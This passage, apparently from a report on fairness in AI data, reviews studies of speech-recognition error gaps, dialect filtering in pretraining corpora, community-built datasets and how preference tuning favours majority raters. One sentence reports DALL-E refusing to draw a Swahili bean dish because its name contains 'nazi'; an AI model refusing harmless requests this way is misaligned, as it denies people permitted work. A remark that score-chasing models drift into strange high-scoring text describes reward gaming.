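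The call-centre test also shows that a model with a lower average error rate can have a larger relative gap between accents. NVIDIA's Parakeet v3 averaged 9.2% and its Canary-1B v2 averaged 11.2%, but Parakeet's error rate on its worst accent was 2.5 times that on its best, compared with 2.3 times for Canary.

### Before and after targeted collection

The Speech Accessibility Project collects and shares recordings from people whose disabilities affect their speech. Its first release, in October 2023, had 253 speakers, all with Parkinson's disease (*Fine-Tuning Automatic Speech Recognition for People with Parkinson's*, 2024). By November 2024 the project covered five conditions, but 74% of the data still came from people with Parkinson's and only 2% from people who had had a stroke (*Personalized Fine-Tuning with Controllable Synthetic Speech from LLM-Generated Transcripts*, 2025).

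The project has since grown. In *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026) further trained a public recogniser from the Parakeet family on about 950 hours of speech from more than 1,100 of the project's speakers. They tested it on 41 people whose voices were not used in training. They report character error rates, which count wrong letters rather than wrong words, so the figures are not comparable with the word error rates above.

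| Condition | Test speakers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | 11 | 7.5% | 4.8% |
| ALS (a disease of the nerves that control movement) | 10 | 8.6% | 5.0% |
| Down syndrome | 7 | 14.7% | 7.0% |
| Cerebral palsy | 9 | 20.4% | 8.5% |
| Stroke | 4 | 20.6% | 8.6% |
| All | 41 | 12.2% | 6.1% |

Errors halved overall and fell for every condition. The estimates for individual conditions are rough, especially the one for stroke, which is based on only four people. The true error rate for stroke before training could have been between 7% and 51%.

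Some of the improvement may also come from familiar sentences. The project gives many speakers the same prompts, so a recogniser can do well on a new voice partly because it has learned the sentence from other people. In a separate analysis of 124 new speakers, Nguyen and colleagues found that training cut errors from 16.2% to 2.6% on familiar sentences, but only from 9.9% to 6.4% on new ones. The second result, still a substantial reduction of about a third, is a better guide to what someone dictating a letter can expect.

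The speakers who were hardest to understand gained most from extra training. Nguyen and colleagues grouped speakers by how well Whisper could transcribe them before the extra training. On new sentences, the training removed 20% of the errors for the easiest group and 41% for the hardest. But the hardest group's character error rate was still 30.6%, down from 51.9%, and nobody has tested whether people can use the recogniser in practice at that level.

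*How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* (Patel, Hutiri and colleagues, 2025) cites a second comparison, involving far more data. It uses Casual Conversations, a collection with speakers of varied ages, genders and skin tones. A recogniser trained on audiobooks had a word error rate of 2.4% on other audiobooks but 34.3% on these speakers. Another, trained on up to two million hours of diverse speech, had a rate of 7.2% on the same speakers. Its training data was both larger and more diverse, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed to the improvement.

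In *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Saha, Bao and Patwari (2026) tested two systems that write down sounds instead of words, using WAXAL, a recent collection of African speech, and other datasets. The average error rate was 56.5% for eight languages they class as low-resource, including Shona, spoken mainly in Zimbabwe, and 41.5% for English, French and Spanish. They did not train either system on the test recordings, so the results measure the gap but don't show how much training on a collection like WAXAL could narrow it.

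### When added data changes little or does harm

Rolf's rule assumes that data from other people never makes a group's error worse, but it sometimes does. Patel and colleagues trained Whisper small further on about 430 hours of Dutch from adult native speakers and then tested it on people reading aloud:

| Dutch speakers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Native adults | 17.1% | 7.8% |
| Native teenagers | 25.5% | 22.4% |
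| Native speakers over 65 | 34.1% | 28.2% |
| Native children | 40.3% | 40.9% |
| Non-native teenagers | 53.8% | 57.7% |
| Non-native adults | 58.1% | 60.8% |

The error rate fell by more than half for the group that supplied the data, but rose slightly for the groups that already had the highest error rates. The extra data also helped when non-native adults talked to a machine instead of reading aloud. Their error rate on that task fell from 73.1% to 58.3%, perhaps because the training data included conversations. But a developer who wanted to help non-native speakers reading aloud would have paid for 430 hours of speech from the wrong group.

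Rolf and colleagues found something similar with images of skin lesions. Nearly half of their 16,965 training images came from one source, which contained only harmless lesions. When they left that source out, the model got better at telling cancers from harmless lesions in images from the other sources. The chance that it rated a random cancer as more suspicious than a random harmless lesion rose from 89.0% to 90.5%.

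Changing a group's share of the data can also have little effect. In *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology*, ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Whisper small on eleven equal-sized sets of audiobook recordings, with women's share rising from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. Before fine-tuning, the word error rate was 11.7% for women and 9.1% for men. After fine-tuning on men's recordings alone, the gap nearly disappeared, with error rates of 8.5% for women and 8.4% for men.

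Whisper had already learned from a vast amount of other speech, so this result does not mean that women's voices are unnecessary. Most of the benefit probably came from adapting to audiobooks. The results were also erratic, with women's error rate at 7.5% when they supplied 70% of the recordings and 9.6% when they supplied 80%. With only 33 test speakers, much of this variation may be chance, so the experiment is weak evidence for any particular mix.

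*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why a group's share of the training data matters in some cases and not others. A neural network converts each input into a long list of numbers before it produces an answer. If inputs with the same correct answer produce similar lists in both of two groups, what the network learns from one group also works for the other.

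One experiment trained a network to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, with some digits colored red and others green. Changing the proportion of red digits in the training data made almost no difference, because the network treats a red 7 much like a green 7. Removing the digits below five from the training data made the network much worse at those digits, because learning that 7 is odd does not help it classify 3.

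Alloula and colleagues also proved a limit on how much a group's accuracy can change if the developer retrains only the network's last step on a different mix. The limit is 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy, where ε measures how far apart the two groups' lists are among inputs with the same correct answer. The value of ε ranges from 0, when the network cannot distinguish the groups, to 1, when their lists never overlap. If ε is 0.02 and overall accuracy changes by 1 percentage point, the group's accuracy changes by at most 5 points. The limit is often loose, and for the low and high digits, where ε was about 0.17, it was at least 34 points.

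Real data followed the same pattern. A model that detected fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays was equally accurate for older patients whether or not its further training included them. A skin lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had not trained on that source. In two larger X-ray models, balancing the data by gender or ethnicity had little effect, while balancing it by image type raised accuracy by about 3 points.

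Before paying for a large collection, a developer could use this method by running a small sample from each group through an existing model and comparing the lists. If the lists overlap, the money may do more good if spent on better recordings from everyone. But the method needs care, because Alloula and colleagues tested images and written comments rather than speech, and they changed each group's share of a fixed total instead of adding data. They also warn that companies could misuse their results to avoid investing in data from marginalised groups. Broad categories increase this risk, because a test that compares white patients with all others could show no effect even if one community among the others badly needs more data.

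## When data about a community misrepresents it

A dataset can contain plenty of material from a group and still misrepresent it if that material doesn't reflect how most members talk or live. Collecting more of the same material then reinforces the error in a model trained on it.

### African American Language in web text

Many Black Americans and some other people speak African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar. For example, "he be driving" means that he drives regularly, and speakers can leave out the "is" in "he is at home". In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) looked for African American Language in twelve open collections of mostly English text for pretraining language models.

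The researchers used a classifier that others had built in 2016 from Twitter posts, which estimates how closely a text matches the language of different US demographic groups. They counted a document as African American Language if that was the most likely match. They searched eight collections in full and took 250-gigabyte samples of the four largest.

The share of documents in African American Language ranged from 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages, to 0.18% in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2. Even the highest figure is less than one document in 500, while about one in seven Americans is Black. A model trained on these collections will therefore get few written examples of the variety. Black Americans may have written a larger share of the documents than this, since many people who speak African American Language write in mainstream English.

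Even these small counts were too high. Three native speakers with a background in linguistics or language technology read 1,054 of the documents from C4, a widely used collection of web pages. They found features of African American Language in 44.7% of the documents to which the classifier had given a probability of 50% to 60%, but in only 23% of those to which it had given more than 90%. Many of the other documents above 90% were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne, which the classifier had apparently learned to associate with Black Twitter users.

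Of the C4 texts that did contain such features, the judges thought 51% were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of these did not look like human writing. The rest included forum posts and companies' social media posts. One company told customers to "Ball out by clicking the link below." The judges also noticed a passage of Hawaiian Creole that a model could mistake for African American Language.

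Song lyrics are another large source. About 12% of the C4 documents that the classifier picked out shared a run of eight tokens with a hip hop song. Deas and colleagues consider this an underestimate because their lyrics collection was incomplete and spellings vary, although a run that short can also match by chance. Hip hop is an important part of Black culture, but people don't ask a chatbot questions in the style of a rap verse, and the training text doesn't label which passages are lyrics.

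The judges also rated 24.5% of the C4 texts as reinforcing stereotypes and 28.9% as inappropriate for a language model to write. These two figures are much less reliable, because the three judges had different ideas of what demeans their community, though all had relevant training. Kappa, which is 0 when judges agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.62 for whether a native speaker had written the text, but only 0.19 for appropriateness and −0.02 for stereotypes.

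### Filters that remove dialects

Developers discard much of the web text they collect, and some of their filters remove far more of one language variety than another. C4's developers dropped pages that contained any word on a list of offensive terms. This shrank the collection by about 8%, from 395 million documents to 365 million, but removed 37% of the documents that a classifier had labelled as African American Language. Sentences that leave out "is" or "are", which had been the most common feature of the African American Language text, became much rarer.

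Newer filters score each page by comparing it with trusted sources such as Wikipedia, estimating how toxic it is or whether it is in English, or using a language model to rate its quality. Deas and colleagues tested sixteen of these filters on documents from RedPajama-v2, half labelled as African American Language and half as the mainstream English associated with white Americans. Thirteen were more likely to keep the mainstream documents. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a model of good text, so reliance on Wikipedia does not obviously explain the disparity.

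The result is weaker evidence of bias than it first appears. The researchers tested documents that the classifier rated at least 80% likely to contain African American Language, but in C4, the judges had found it in fewer than a third of such documents. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, the filters may often have been rejecting lists of rappers' names, as a developer would want.

A separate test used transcribed conversations, tweets and lyrics whose origin the researchers knew. Eleven of the sixteen filters were more likely to keep the conversations than the tweets or lyrics, but the test had no mainstream English for comparison. Because transcribed conversations are scarce online, loosening the filters alone would bring back more tweets, lyrics and spam but very little everyday speech. A developer who wants everyday speech would have to collect it with the speakers' help.

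*Advancing Data Equity* (Cunningham, Shao and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research showing that Perspective, a tool that scores comments for toxicity, gave disproportionately high scores to tweets with features of African American English. A developer who filtered training data with such a tool would remove harmless posts along with abuse.

Deas and colleagues did not train language models on these collections, so their study measures the data's flaws but not how much harm they do. They cite research in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English. Better data may therefore be more useful for helping a model understand these users than for teaching it to talk like them.

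### Scripts, outside labels and merged categories

Scripted recordings leave out a speaker's grammar as well as her vocabulary. For example, a speaker of African American Language who reads "he is at home" from a screen can't drop the "is". Checkers can make this worse by rejecting informal forms, as they did in the Persian collection. A speech recogniser trained on such recordings may write "he is at home" when she says "he at home", and the transcript will look right to anyone who didn't hear her.

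A dataset can also misrepresent a community by drawing mostly on the members who are easiest to reach. Most contributors to the Kenyan speech collection had been to college, and a student in Nairobi may mix far more English into her Kikuyu than her grandmother does. If the data is labeled only "Kikuyu", a developer can't tell what kind of speakers it came from.

Members of a community may notice things in language about them that outside labelers miss, but people do not always prefer the members' labels. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) asked 110 disabled people to find, explain and correct wording that demeans disabled people in short stories. More than 100 other disabled people then compared these annotations with those of GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. This second group agreed equally with both sets but preferred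 the model's, which they found more consistent and accessible, though they valued the emotional depth of the human annotations. GPT-4o had also written the stories, so the result may not hold for stories written by people.

The participants also disagreed with each other. In one story, a blind woman feels "a sense of accomplishment" as the smell of fresh coffee fills the room. A third of participants marked this as ableist, for reasons such as excessive praise. If a dataset recorded only that "the disability community" objected, it would misrepresent the other two thirds.

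Machine-translated Wikipedia pages and simulated survey respondents can replace a group's own words, and broad categories can erase differences between groups. *The World Wide Recipe* (Magomere, Ishida and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the latter from World Cuisines, a food dataset built from Wikipedia and its sister sites. The dataset has ten entries for Italian stuffed pasta but only one for "pottage", which it assigns to many countries and illustrates with a potato dish with truffle. In Nigeria, pottage is a category of dishes, like soup or stew, that includes adalu, úkwà and akìdì.

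### World Wide Dishes

The three Nigerian pottages come from World Wide Dishes, a collection of volunteers' descriptions of food from their own lives. A South African researcher at Oxford started it in 2023 and invited people from African machine learning networks, such as Deep Learning Indaba and AI Saturdays Lagos, to help lead it. In *The Human Labour of Data Work*, Hall, Dalal and colleagues (2025) describe how they and others became "community ambassadors" for their home countries. Social media posts brought in few contributions, so the ambassadors approached friends and relatives one by one.

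At their request, the organisers also built a website that worked over slow 2G phone connections and put a short summary in front of the university's long consent form. Contributors in the Democratic Republic of the Congo could not get online at all, so their ambassador filled in the form for them.

By the end of April 2024 the collection had 765 dishes from 106 countries, with names in 131 languages. Contributors gave the local name, region and ingredients, and often the utensils, drinks and occasions that go with the dish. Many had to ask their mothers or grandmothers, because the information was not online. World Cuisines had no match for 462 of the dishes, though some may appear there under a different spelling.

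Magomere and colleagues then used dish names to test three image generators. They chose 30 dishes from each of five African countries, along with a set of US dishes, and asked people from each country to review the pictures. This is how often the picture showed the right food:

| Country | DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria | 5.1% | 28.8% | 9.5% |
| Cameroon | 19.0% | 14.6% | 3.0% |
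| Kenya | 22.8% | 39.3% | 16.2% |
| Nigeria | 18.0% | 15.6% | 4.4% |
| South Africa | 31.9% | 54.1% | 16.4% |
| United States | 76.9% | 83.2% | 41.6% |

For Nigeria, DALL-E 3 drew food 95% of the time, but usually the wrong food. When the generators couldn't reproduce an African dish, they tended to draw a soup or stew with random vegetables, often in a rough clay bowl. Reviewers called 31.5% of the Nigerian pictures disturbing, compared with 3.1% of the American ones. DALL-E also refused to draw *maharagwe ya nazi*, a Swahili name for kidney beans in coconut milk, presumably because of the word *nazi*.

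Some of the gap could come from stricter reviewers in some countries, since each country's reviewers judged only their own food and some dishes had a single reviewer. But strictness is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 83% to 16%. All three generators date from 2022 or 2023, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

The project improved evaluation by exposing errors that a test based on Wikipedia would probably miss. The researchers did not train a generator on the data, so they have not shown that such data improves one. Hall and colleagues evaluated only the process, using project documents and the recollections of nine organisers. They credit the ambassadors with making the collection possible, but had no similar project without ambassadors to compare it with.

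### Image libraries made by disability organisations

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes an attempt to turn a community's judgements into an automatic test. The researchers worked with a Kenyan organisation for people with vision impairments, a Kenyan organisation for people of short stature and a US organisation for people with dwarfism. Each signed a contract to collect 400 photographs, describe them in detail and release the dataset, with payment for its time over three to four months.

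The photographs show the community as it wants to be seen, which the researchers call "preferred representation". The Kenyan organisation for people with vision impairments held a workshop with 16 people and consulted more than 50 others on trips to schools and colleges. It wanted pictures in which blind students place their hands correctly on a device, study alongside sighted classmates and do varied activities. A picture could still get a high rating if the device was slightly wrong.

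To build a community scorer, the researchers took 100 descriptions from each library and gave them to three image generators. One person, the organisation's community lead, rated the resulting 300 pictures from 1 to 5. The researchers then trained Phi-4-Multimodal, a small Microsoft model that can process images, to predict the ratings.

They tested each scorer on 90 to 120 pictures made from new descriptions and rated by the same lead. The table gives Kendall's tau, which compares the scorer's ranking of each pair of pictures with the lead's. Tau is 1 if the two always agree, 0 if they agree as often as they disagree, and −1 if they always disagree.

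| Community | Phi-4 without training on ratings | LLaVAScore, an existing measure | Community scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision impairment, Kenya | −0.05 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Short stature, Kenya | −0.06 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Dwarfism, US | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.50 means that the scorer and the lead ranked 75% of pairs the same way, and a tau of 0.22 means that they agreed on 61%. Training on the ratings produced a statistically significant improvement over the untrained model for all three communities. The advantage over LLaVAScore was not significant after the researchers corrected for three comparisons, so a developer can't yet be sure that a scorer is worth the extra work.

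The researchers also used the scorers to filter pictures, keeping only those with a predicted rating of 4 or 5. The untrained model kept 95% to 100% of the pictures that the leads had rated 1 or 2, while the community scorers kept 20% to 50%. The community scorers also kept 69% to 90% of the pictures that the leads had rated 4 or 5.

A filter can only choose among the pictures it receives. If a generator cannot draw a blind professor lecturing without adding a blindfold, the filter can only reject every attempt. The researchers did not retrain any of the generators, so the measured gains are in evaluation and filtering.

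### Whose views a small dataset reflects

One objection to both projects is that they replace the web's biases with those of a few organisers. Four people supplied all 85 Algerian dishes in World Wide Dishes, and one person supplied all 33 from the Philippines. Most of the organisers are machine learning researchers, and they recruited through people they knew. Each disability scorer was trained on one person's ratings.

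Magomere and colleagues accept that their sample is skewed, but say this is partly deliberate, because they wanted dishes missing from other datasets. Organisers from a community can also notice gaps that outsiders would miss. The Nigerian ambassador realised that the collection had too little from the Hausa, one of the country's largest ethnic groups, and asked a Hausa acquaintance to spread the word, which worked only because she knew someone to ask.

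Whether the skew matters depends on what the data is for. Four Algerians are enough to establish that a picture shows the wrong dish, but not to show what Algerians usually eat. A generator trained on their 85 dishes could learn to present one family's cooking as the national cuisine.

To check the Kenyan lead's ratings, the researchers only had the same person rate some of the pictures again six months later. The two sets of ratings agreed moderately, with a kappa of 0.54, weighted to penalise large disagreements more heavily. The scorer's agreement with the lead was 0.24. Neither figure shows whether other blind Kenyans would agree with the lead, which the researchers could check by asking several of them to rate the same pictures independently. The case for a single rater is that the lead has consulted the community and speaks with its authority, while separate ratings from people who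 had not taken part might be less consistent.

Members might disagree for good reason, because a community does not always want to be shown as most of its members live. The Kenyan organisation wants to show blind students succeeding in well-equipped, inclusive classrooms, partly to counter the belief that educating them is pointless. A student whose school has no braille equipment might prefer pictures that show the shortage. The organisation's choice seems right for advertisements but could mislead in a news illustration.

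### Whether participation gives people power

Taking part can also place a heavy burden on people without giving them much control. World Wide Dishes had no money to pay contributors, and some ambassadors felt uneasy about asking friends and relatives to work for free. Organisers ran the groups through their personal WhatsApp accounts, which blurred the line between work and private life. Some people who reviewed the generated pictures found them distressing, and the organisers added warnings only after reviewers complained. Smith and colleagues argue that expecting disabled people to continually correct everyone else's language is an unfair division of labour, even when they are paid.

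Cunningham and colleagues, who studied the views of US language-data workers, discuss the related charge of "diversity-washing", in which a company can advertise a more diverse dataset while bypassing the community's consent or keeping every important decision to itself.

Both projects partly address these problems. World Wide Dishes told volunteers how much work to expect and what the data was for, and contributors helped choose the questions on the form. The disability project paid its organisations and removed the most offensive pictures before the leads saw them. Its scorers also reduce the work of repeated correction, since a lead rates 300 pictures once and the scorer can then assess thousands. In a related study, *Terms of Care* (2026), three disability communities wrote licences for their own image datasets by choosing from a set of possible terms.

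These measures give communities some control over their data but very little over the companies that make image generators. The disability organisations can decide who gets access to their photographs, but they cannot make a company use their scorer or withdraw a generator that fails it. Hall and colleagues warn against telling potential participants that they must take part or be excluded, because better data may not stop the exclusion. A company that wanted to offer more than consultation could agree in advance to delay a release if the community's scorer, checked by community members, rejected most of the generator's pictures.

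## How averaging people's ratings favours the majority

In the disability project, one community lead for each organisation rated all the pictures, so nobody had to reconcile different opinions. Most projects collect ratings from several people and need a rule for combining ratings that differ.

### Majority voting

Under majority voting, the developer records the label that most raters chose. If two of three raters call a comment abusive, the developer labels it abusive in the training data and leaves out the third rater's answer.

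Majority voting works well when a question has a right answer and raters make their mistakes independently. If each rater is right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of five 94%. But majority voting also tends to discard the views of a minority who disagree for a reason. Suppose 20% of raters find a certain joke demeaning and 80% don't. With three randomly chosen raters, the joke gets the label "demeaning" 10% of the time. With five raters this falls to 6%, and with a hundred it is practically zero. Hiring more raters therefore makes factual labels more accurate, but it also makes the minority's view less likely to determine the label.

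Some developers replace the simple count with a statistical model that gives more weight to raters it estimates to be reliable, based partly on how often they agree with the others. Munir and colleagues object that this treats people as noisy sensors all measuring the same thing. As with checks that penalise disagreement, a rater whose community sees the joke differently has even less influence.

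### How a reward model turns choices into scores

In preference tuning, raters usually compare two responses instead of labelling one. Most reward models turn these choices into scores with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses, and the probability depends only on the gap between them. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

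The training program compares these probabilities with the choices people made and gives the reward model a penalty of −ln(q) for each choice, where q is the probability the model assigned to it. The penalty is 0.11 for a choice assigned a probability of 90% and 2.30 for one assigned 10%. If a share p of raters prefers A, the average penalty is lowest when the predicted probability of A is also p, which means a score gap of ln(p/(1 − p)). The method also applies beyond text. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a guide to the kind of model behind many image generators, describes the same way of fitting scores to people's choices.

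Each response has a single score, so the formula treats all raters as sharing one underlying preference and any disagreement as random. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that in practice raters differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency.

### What happens to a minority of one in five

Suppose 80% of raters belong to group 1, and 70% of them prefer response A to response B. The other 20% belong to group 2, and only 10% of them prefer A. The share of all raters who prefer A is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58. The reward model therefore learns to score A higher than B by ln(0.58/0.42) ≈ 0.32, although nine out of ten people in group 2 prefer B.

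The developer then tunes the language model to produce responses with high scores. A model that chases the score alone can drift into strange text that happens to score well, so the developer subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. As *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) sets out, the usual goal is to maximise:

average score − β × distance from the starting model

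The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(score/β), then rescales the results so they add up to 1. If the starting model gives A and B equal odds and β is 0.1, the new odds are e^(0.32/0.1), or about 25 to 1, so the tuned model produces A about 96% of the time.

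Pooling the ratings and tuning the model each contribute to this result. Pooling means that group 1 outvotes group 2. Tuning then turns a slim majority into near-uniform behaviour, and how far it goes depends on β:

| Penalty strength (β) | How often the tuned model produces A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 99.8% |

With β at 1, the model would reproduce the raters' split exactly. The minority would still be outvoted, but its members would often see the response they prefer.

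Before tuning, a person from either group had a 50% chance of getting the response they preferred. After tuning with β at 0.1, the chance rises to 68% for group 1 and falls to 13% for group 2. The average across everyone rises from 50% to 57%, so a developer who looks only at the average will think tuning has worked.

The outcome also depends heavily on how many raters are recruited from each group, even if no one's opinion changes. If group 2 made up a third of the raters, the pooled vote would be a tie. If it made up 40%, the tuned model would produce A only 17% of the time, and group 1 would mostly lose out instead.

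In real training, a language model can give countless possible responses, and developers usually stop training before it reaches the best solution. They also rarely train a reward model on many ratings of the same pair of responses, so it has to learn general patterns, such as a preference for short answers. It may then apply the majority's preferences to requests where nobody in the minority rated the responses.

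Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on people's choices without a separate reward model, but it relies on the same formula. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that DPO therefore has the same difficulty with raters who want different things, since nothing in the method determines whose preferences count.

### What pooled choices conceal

A developer who sees that 58% of raters prefer A cannot tell whether two groups disagree sharply or everyone is slightly inclined towards A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying hidden groups of raters requires rankings of at least three responses, not just choices between pairs. Developers who record raters' age or ethnicity can compare those groups directly, but will miss any division they didn't ask about.

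Sometimes no set of scores can represent what the raters want. Suppose three equally large groups rank three responses as follows:

- Group 1 prefers A to B and B to C.
- Group 2 prefers B to C and C to A.
- Group 3 prefers C to A and A to B.

Two thirds of raters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The Bradley–Terry formula fits these preferences best by giving all three responses the same score, as if nobody had a preference.

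Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated a similar conflict with 60 artificial raters, split equally into groups that favoured concise, detailed or technical responses. A single reward model predicted one group's choices 56% of the time and the other two groups' only 40% and 41%. Its overall accuracy was 47%, worse than a coin toss. The paper describes the best-served group as the majority, but all three groups were the same size, so the result shows that pooling can fail most raters even when no group outnumbers the others. The simulation is weak evidence about real people, whose preferences rarely divide so neatly.

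### PRISM: 1,500 people rate 21 models

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 participants on the crowdwork platform Prolific. The participants first described themselves and what they wanted from a language model. Then 1,396 of them chatted with the models, usually in six conversations: two on any subject, two on something important to their values and two on something controversial where they lived.

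Up to four models answered each participant's opening message. The participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100, then continued with the highest-rated model. This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated responses. Participants earned £9 an hour, and the task took 70 minutes on average.

To get both depth and breadth, the researchers used samples matched to the census on age, sex and ethnicity for the United States and Britain, and ran separate studies in other countries. They set quotas for these studies so that a few countries with many crowdworkers would not dominate, and balanced men and women where they could.

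The sample still does not represent the world's population. Its members were born in 75 countries but lived in only 38, and 48% lived in the United States or Britain. None lived in India, China or Nigeria. Everyone had to be fluent in English, 65% were white, and 59% had a university degree. There were 31 Muslims and 5 Hindus. Quotas could not fix these imbalances. In Africa, for example, every eligible Prolific worker lived in South Africa.

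Even after the researchers removed some people to make the samples match the census better, the British sample still had too few people over 65 and the American one too many white people. The corrected samples had only 243 and 230 members, respectively.

All 21 models date from 2023 or earlier and include GPT-4 and Claude 2, so the rankings are of little use for judging current products. The rankings varied with who was asked. Mistral 7B, a small model, ranked seven places higher among people born in Africa than it did overall. But only 118 participants were born there, 91 of them in South Africa, and even random samples of 100 people produced noticeably different rankings.

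People also disagreed about the models' responses when they asked the same thing. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists. The disagreement therefore did not arise only because different people talked about different subjects.

### Who chooses the model, and who has to use it

Kirk and colleagues used the ratings to test what happens when a few people choose a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew panels from the American and British samples and treated the model each panel rated highest on average as that panel's choice. Some panels had 10, 20, 50 or 100 people drawn at random. Others had 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 and over. The researchers then measured how much the whole sample, and the groups left out of each panel, liked the panel's choice.

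Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that people liked less. In the American sample, all-male panels also tended to make worse choices for the population as a whole than mixed panels of the same size.

The choices of all-white panels tended to get higher average ratings from the American sample as a whole than those of mixed panels, but lower ratings from people who were not white. This is possible whenever the majority is large enough. If 70% of people rate one model two points higher than another and 30% rate it three points lower, the first model's average rating is half a point higher.

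An all-white panel of 100 also contains more white people than a mixed panel of the same size, so it probably identifies the white majority's favourite more reliably. The surplus of white people in the sample may have helped too, by giving their ratings extra weight in the average.

In the American sample, no model was the top choice more than 45% of the time. Participants usually saw four models at once, so a model no better than the rest would be the top choice about 25% of the time. The most popular model was therefore clearly better than average, but people preferred another model more than half the time.

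The experiment shows, with real ratings, that a model with a higher average rating can be worse for a minority. It covers only the choice between finished models, and no new model was trained on the panels' ratings, so it does not show how much preference tuning harms a minority.

### American and German raters

Ali, Zhao and colleagues trained models on different people's ratings in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2026). They recruited 1,095 people on Prolific, about half in the United States and half in Germany. Each person read five responses from a model without safety training to messages about gender. Many of the messages were hostile, such as a question about why women are so annoying. Participants rated how toxic, stereotyped, emotionally aware, sensitive and helpful each response was on a five-point scale, which gave 27,375 ratings.

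On average, three people rated each response, and in 85% of cases they did not all give the same answer. The figure is high partly because it counts even the difference between "agree" and "strongly agree". Three people who picked answers at random would differ 96% of the time.

Some differences followed group lines. The paper reports that men rated responses "18% less toxic" than women did, but the extended version (2025) makes clear that such figures are changes in odds. The last column below translates them into shares of people:

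| Raters | Compared with | Judgement | Odds ratio | Share who agree if half the comparison group does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxic | 0.82 | 45% |
| Men | Women | Stereotyped | 0.79 | 44% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotionally aware | 1.27 | 56% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitive | 1.28 | 56% |
| Black people | White people | Emotionally aware | 1.44 | 59% |
| Black people | White people | Sensitive | 1.58 | 61% |
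| Aged 51 to 60 | Aged 18 to 30 | Helpful | 0.59 | 37% |

The researchers tested 70 differences, and only these seven were statistically significant. Three or four would probably appear by chance, but most of the seven are too strong for chance to explain well. Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five judgements.

Knowing a person's group also does little to predict how they will rate. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, was between 0.33 and 0.44 for toxicity within each group the researchers compared, and women disagreed with one another as much as men did.

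Next, the researchers used DPO to fine-tune seven small and medium-sized models on ratings from one group at a time. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those trained on men's. Models trained on white people's ratings scored 0.046 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on Black people's.

OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini gave these scores, and its judgements agreed with those of two human experts about 85% of the time on 50 responses. The lower score still doesn't show that Black users would find the second set of models less emotionally aware. If GPT-4o-mini scores emotional awareness more as the white raters did, it will give higher scores to models trained on their ratings.

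### What happens when developers keep the disagreement

Ali and colleagues also compared five ways to handle disagreement, using the toxicity ratings from all participants. Every method made the models less toxic, but by very different amounts:

| Training data | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | 0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | 0.229 |
| Majority label | 0.158 |
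| One rating for each response, chosen at random | 0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. The researchers conclude that disagreement among raters carries useful information and that including more perspectives makes models safer.

However, the comparison is not quite fair to majority voting. Keeping every rating gave the models 5,475 ratings to learn from, whereas majority voting left one label for each of 1,761 responses, and requiring full agreement left only about 250 labels. Three raters with five options can easily all disagree, and the researchers broke such ties at random, so the "majority" label was often just one person's rating. This may be why majority voting did little better than picking a rating at random.

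The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because averaging also leaves one label per response and did almost as well as keeping every rating. An average preserves some information about how strongly people felt. In another test, reducing the five-point scale to a yes-or-no answer lowered the benefit from 0.242 to 0.198. This suggests that developers should collect and keep detailed ratings.

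The study gives less support to the idea that keeping disagreement protects minorities. Averaging can hide a minority's view too, yet it worked well here. The study also measured the outcome with a single toxicity score from GPT-4o-mini. To find out whether minority raters benefited, the researchers would have had to ask them to rate the new models' responses.

### When disagreement is an error

If raters disagree about the capital of France, some of them are wrong, and checking a reference book is better than taking a vote. But adding more raters will not settle whether abortion is wrong. Kirk and colleagues use these two questions to mark the ends of a range, and many ratings fall somewhere in between.

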